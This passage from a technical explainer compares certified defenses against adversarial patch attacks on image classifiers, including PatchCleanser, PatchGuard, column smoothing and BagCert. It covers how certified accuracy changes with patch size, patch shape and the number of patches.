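Overestimating the patch size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's two-mask test depends only on the masks, so the same images pass even if the actual patch is smaller than planned. If the defender prepares for a 64×64 patch and the attacker uses a 32×32 one, PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.1% if the defender had planned for 32×32. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating barely affects clean accuracy.

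PatchGuard can recover part of the loss with a finer proof. If the patch is smaller than planned, the attacker can erase the true class's evidence only from a smaller area, and the oversized window also removes some clean evidence for the wrong class. Let t be the wrong class's evidence outside the patch's reach, and let k be the most clean evidence for that class in any window that covers all the corrupted features. With the default threshold, the wrong class's score is at most t − k instead of t.

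The results below, from the PatchGuard paper by Xiang and colleagues, are for BagNet-17 on ImageNette. A dash means the patch is larger than planned, so there is no guarantee.

| Window sized for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patch | 95.2% | 89.0% | – | – |
| 2% patch | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | – |
| 3% patch | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
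| 4.5% patch | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

Without the finer proof, a window sized for a 3% patch would certify only 83.0% of images, even against smaller patches. Overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy more on CIFAR-10, where it falls from 63.8% to 52.8% against a 2×2 patch if the window is sized for an 8×8 patch.

### How large can the patch be?

PatchCleanser still certifies some ImageNet images when the patch covers a quarter of the pixels. The table shows results for its vision transformer, using 36 masks in every case. The mask sizes come from the formula for covering mask sets.

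| Patch | Share of the image | Mask | Share under one mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2% | 64×64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90×90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 130×130 | 34% | 20.5% |

In the last row, two masks can together hide about 65% of the photograph, yet the model classifies a fifth of the images correctly under every pair of masks. Clean accuracy in that row is above 80%. It drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when the masks are large enough for a 192×192 patch.

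Derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet certify no ImageNet images once the patch is 96 pixels wide. For derandomized smoothing, this follows from the required vote margin. On the 299-pixel images that Levine and Feizi used, the same patch is about 128 pixels wide and touches 128 + 25 − 1 = 152 columns, so the winning class would need a lead of 304 votes when there are only 299.

Clipped BagNet has no such hard limit. With BagNet-17, a 96-pixel patch corrupts 14×14 = 196 of the 676 features, so the true class must lead by more than 392 across the other 480 features. That requires an average lead of about 0.8 per feature, out of a maximum of 2, and the network's votes are too weak to reach it.

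PatchGuard certifies 50.7% of ImageNette images against a 96×96 patch, with 91.1% clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues show with five photographs that a square of that size can hide the whole object. ImageNette has only ten classes, so the network can probably identify some of these images from the background.

### Strips and other shapes

Column smoothing can't certify a prediction against a horizontal strip that spans the image. A strip 5 pixels high and 224 pixels wide covers 2.2% of a 224×224 image, about as much as a 32×32 square, but it crosses every column, so the attacker can change all 224 votes. A full-width strip one pixel high does the same with 0.4% of the pixels. If the 5-pixel strip is vertical instead, it can change only 5 + 19 − 1 = 23 votes, where 19 is the width in pixels of the column each vote is based on. The winning class then needs a lead of more than 46 votes, compared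 with more than 100 for a 32×32 square.

Metzen and Yatsura tested this weakness on CIFAR-10 with patches of 24 pixels in different shapes. The table shows how many votes each shape can affect, assuming columns 4 pixels wide and BagCert's 7×7 receptive fields.

| Patch (width × height) | Columns touched, of 32 | Lead needed | BagCert regions reached, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24×1 | 27 | 54 | 210 |
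| 12×2 | 15 | 30 | 144 |
| 6×4 | 9 | 18 | 120 |
| 1×24 | 4 | 8 | 210 |

A lead of 54 votes is impossible when there are only 32, and a lead of 30 requires near unanimity. In the experiment, column smoothing's certified accuracy fell close to zero for the 24×1 and 12×2 patches, while BagCert's stayed at 40% or more for every shape. Metzen and Yatsura argue that attackers have no reason to prefer square patches, so they don't accept column smoothing as a general patch defense.

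There are several possible replies, none of them free:

- **Rows instead of columns.** This only turns the problem on its side, since a vertical strip crosses every row.
- **One count of rows and columns together.** With 224 of each, the horizontal strip touches all 224 columns and 23 rows. It reaches 247 of 448 votes, more than half, so no lead is large enough.
- **Blocks.** On CIFAR-10, with 12×12 blocks, a strip one pixel high and as wide as the image touches 384 of 1,024 blocks. A certificate is possible, but it takes a lead of 768 votes, compared with 512 for a 5×5 square.
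- **Separate labels from rows, columns and blocks.** MajorCert returns the label that most of the three choose. A horizontal strip can control the column label, but the other two outvote it if both hold. The block label has to survive strips in either direction, so it is the likely weak point. The CIFAR-10 result for MajorCert is for 5×5 squares and doesn't show how often this would work.

Small receptive fields work better against oddly shaped patches because a patch can reach only the votes near it. A diagonal line one pixel wide across a CIFAR-10 image crosses every row and column, but it reaches only 374 of BagCert's 1,024 regions. BagCert's certificate applies to any list of areas the patch might cover, whatever their shape.

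PatchGuard can handle rectangles too, by calculating the height and width of its window separately. For nine patch shapes of 2,112 to 2,304 pixels, its certified accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%, with 14.2% for the 48×48 square. The shape matters little here because the window grows only from 64 features for the square to 80 for the longest rectangles. But these results all assume that the defender knew the shape in advance.

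#### Six rectangles that cover all the others

PatchCleanser can protect against many shapes at once if its mask set covers all of them. Xiang and colleagues considered every rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image, from one-pixel lines to 22×22 squares. Every such rectangle fits inside one of six:

| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that contains it (height × width) |
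|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5×224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12×83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23×38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39×20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84×12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224×5 |

A patch 10 pixels high, for example, can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 rectangle. The defense makes masks for each of the six rectangles and runs double masking with all of them, and the proof doesn't change.

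On 500 ImageNet images, this certified 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square alone. The drop was smaller on ImageNette, from 96.6% to 91.8%, and on CIFAR-10, from 92.6% to 82.6%. Clean accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on ImageNette. The gains may come from using more masks in the second round, which makes a wrong label from a single mask less likely to pass the test.

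The larger mask set takes more computation. With six mask positions per axis, the two full-length strips would need 6 masks each and the other four rectangles 36 each. That makes 156 masks and 12,246 pairs to check, instead of 666.

### Several patches

Two patches close together may fit inside one larger square, which the defender can treat as a single patch. If the patches are far apart, a square containing both may cover most of the image.

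PatchCleanser instead treats a combination of K masks as one mask. If the attacker has K patches, some combination hides all of them. The proof then works as before, but two-mask correctness must hold for every pair of combinations, and each pair contains up to 2K masks. For two patches, the classifier has to predict the right label under any four masks.

Resisting two patches is much harder than resisting one patch with the same total number of pixels. Xiang and colleagues compared two squares, each covering 1% of the image, with one square covering 2%, on 500 images from each dataset.

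| Dataset | Certified, one 2% square | Certified, two 1% squares |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% |

PatchGuard could remove the individual features with the most evidence instead of one window, so the position of the patches would no longer matter. The limit on a wrong class's score would stay the same, but the true class could lose its strongest features from all over the image, which would lower certified accuracy.

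For voting defenses, the extension is simple. If one patch can reach Δ votes, K patches can reach at most KΔ, and the winner needs a lead of more than

2KΔ

Three 32×32 patches would require a lead of more than 300 votes, which is impossible with 224 columns, each 19 pixels wide. BagCert can in principle tolerate more patches because its receptive fields are small. On ImageNet, one 32×32 patch reaches 144 of its 3,136 regions, so ten patches would require a lead of more than 2,880. Few if any photographs are likely to produce such a lead.

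The round-trip results in the MRCert paper also apply to two patches, because both cases require a lead of more than 4Δ for voting and a stable label under four masks for masking. Zhou and colleagues point out this equivalence for PatchCURE, the masking defense in their comparison. These are the ImageNet figures.

| Patch size | Voting, one patch | Voting, two patches | PatchCURE, one patch | PatchCURE, two patches |
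|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 50.9% | 30.5% | 63.5% | 38.7% |
| 32×32 | 41.2% | 12.1% | 53.4% | 15.6% |

Against two patches of 48×48 pixels, neither defense certified any 224×224 images. Voting could not certify any because each patch reaches 48 + 19 − 1 = 66 columns, so the winner would need a lead of more than 264 votes when only 224 are cast.

PatchCURE fails for a different reason. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested divides the image into 14 vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide. A 48-pixel patch can touch four strips, so each mask has to hide four. The certificate allows for four masks, which together can hide all 14 strips and leave no image content for the classifier to use.

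The tall masks cause this failure, which doesn't apply to masking in general. PatchCleanser's square masks for a 48-pixel patch would measure 77×77 pixels, and four of them hide at most 47% of the image. A certificate against two such patches is therefore possible in principle, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this version.
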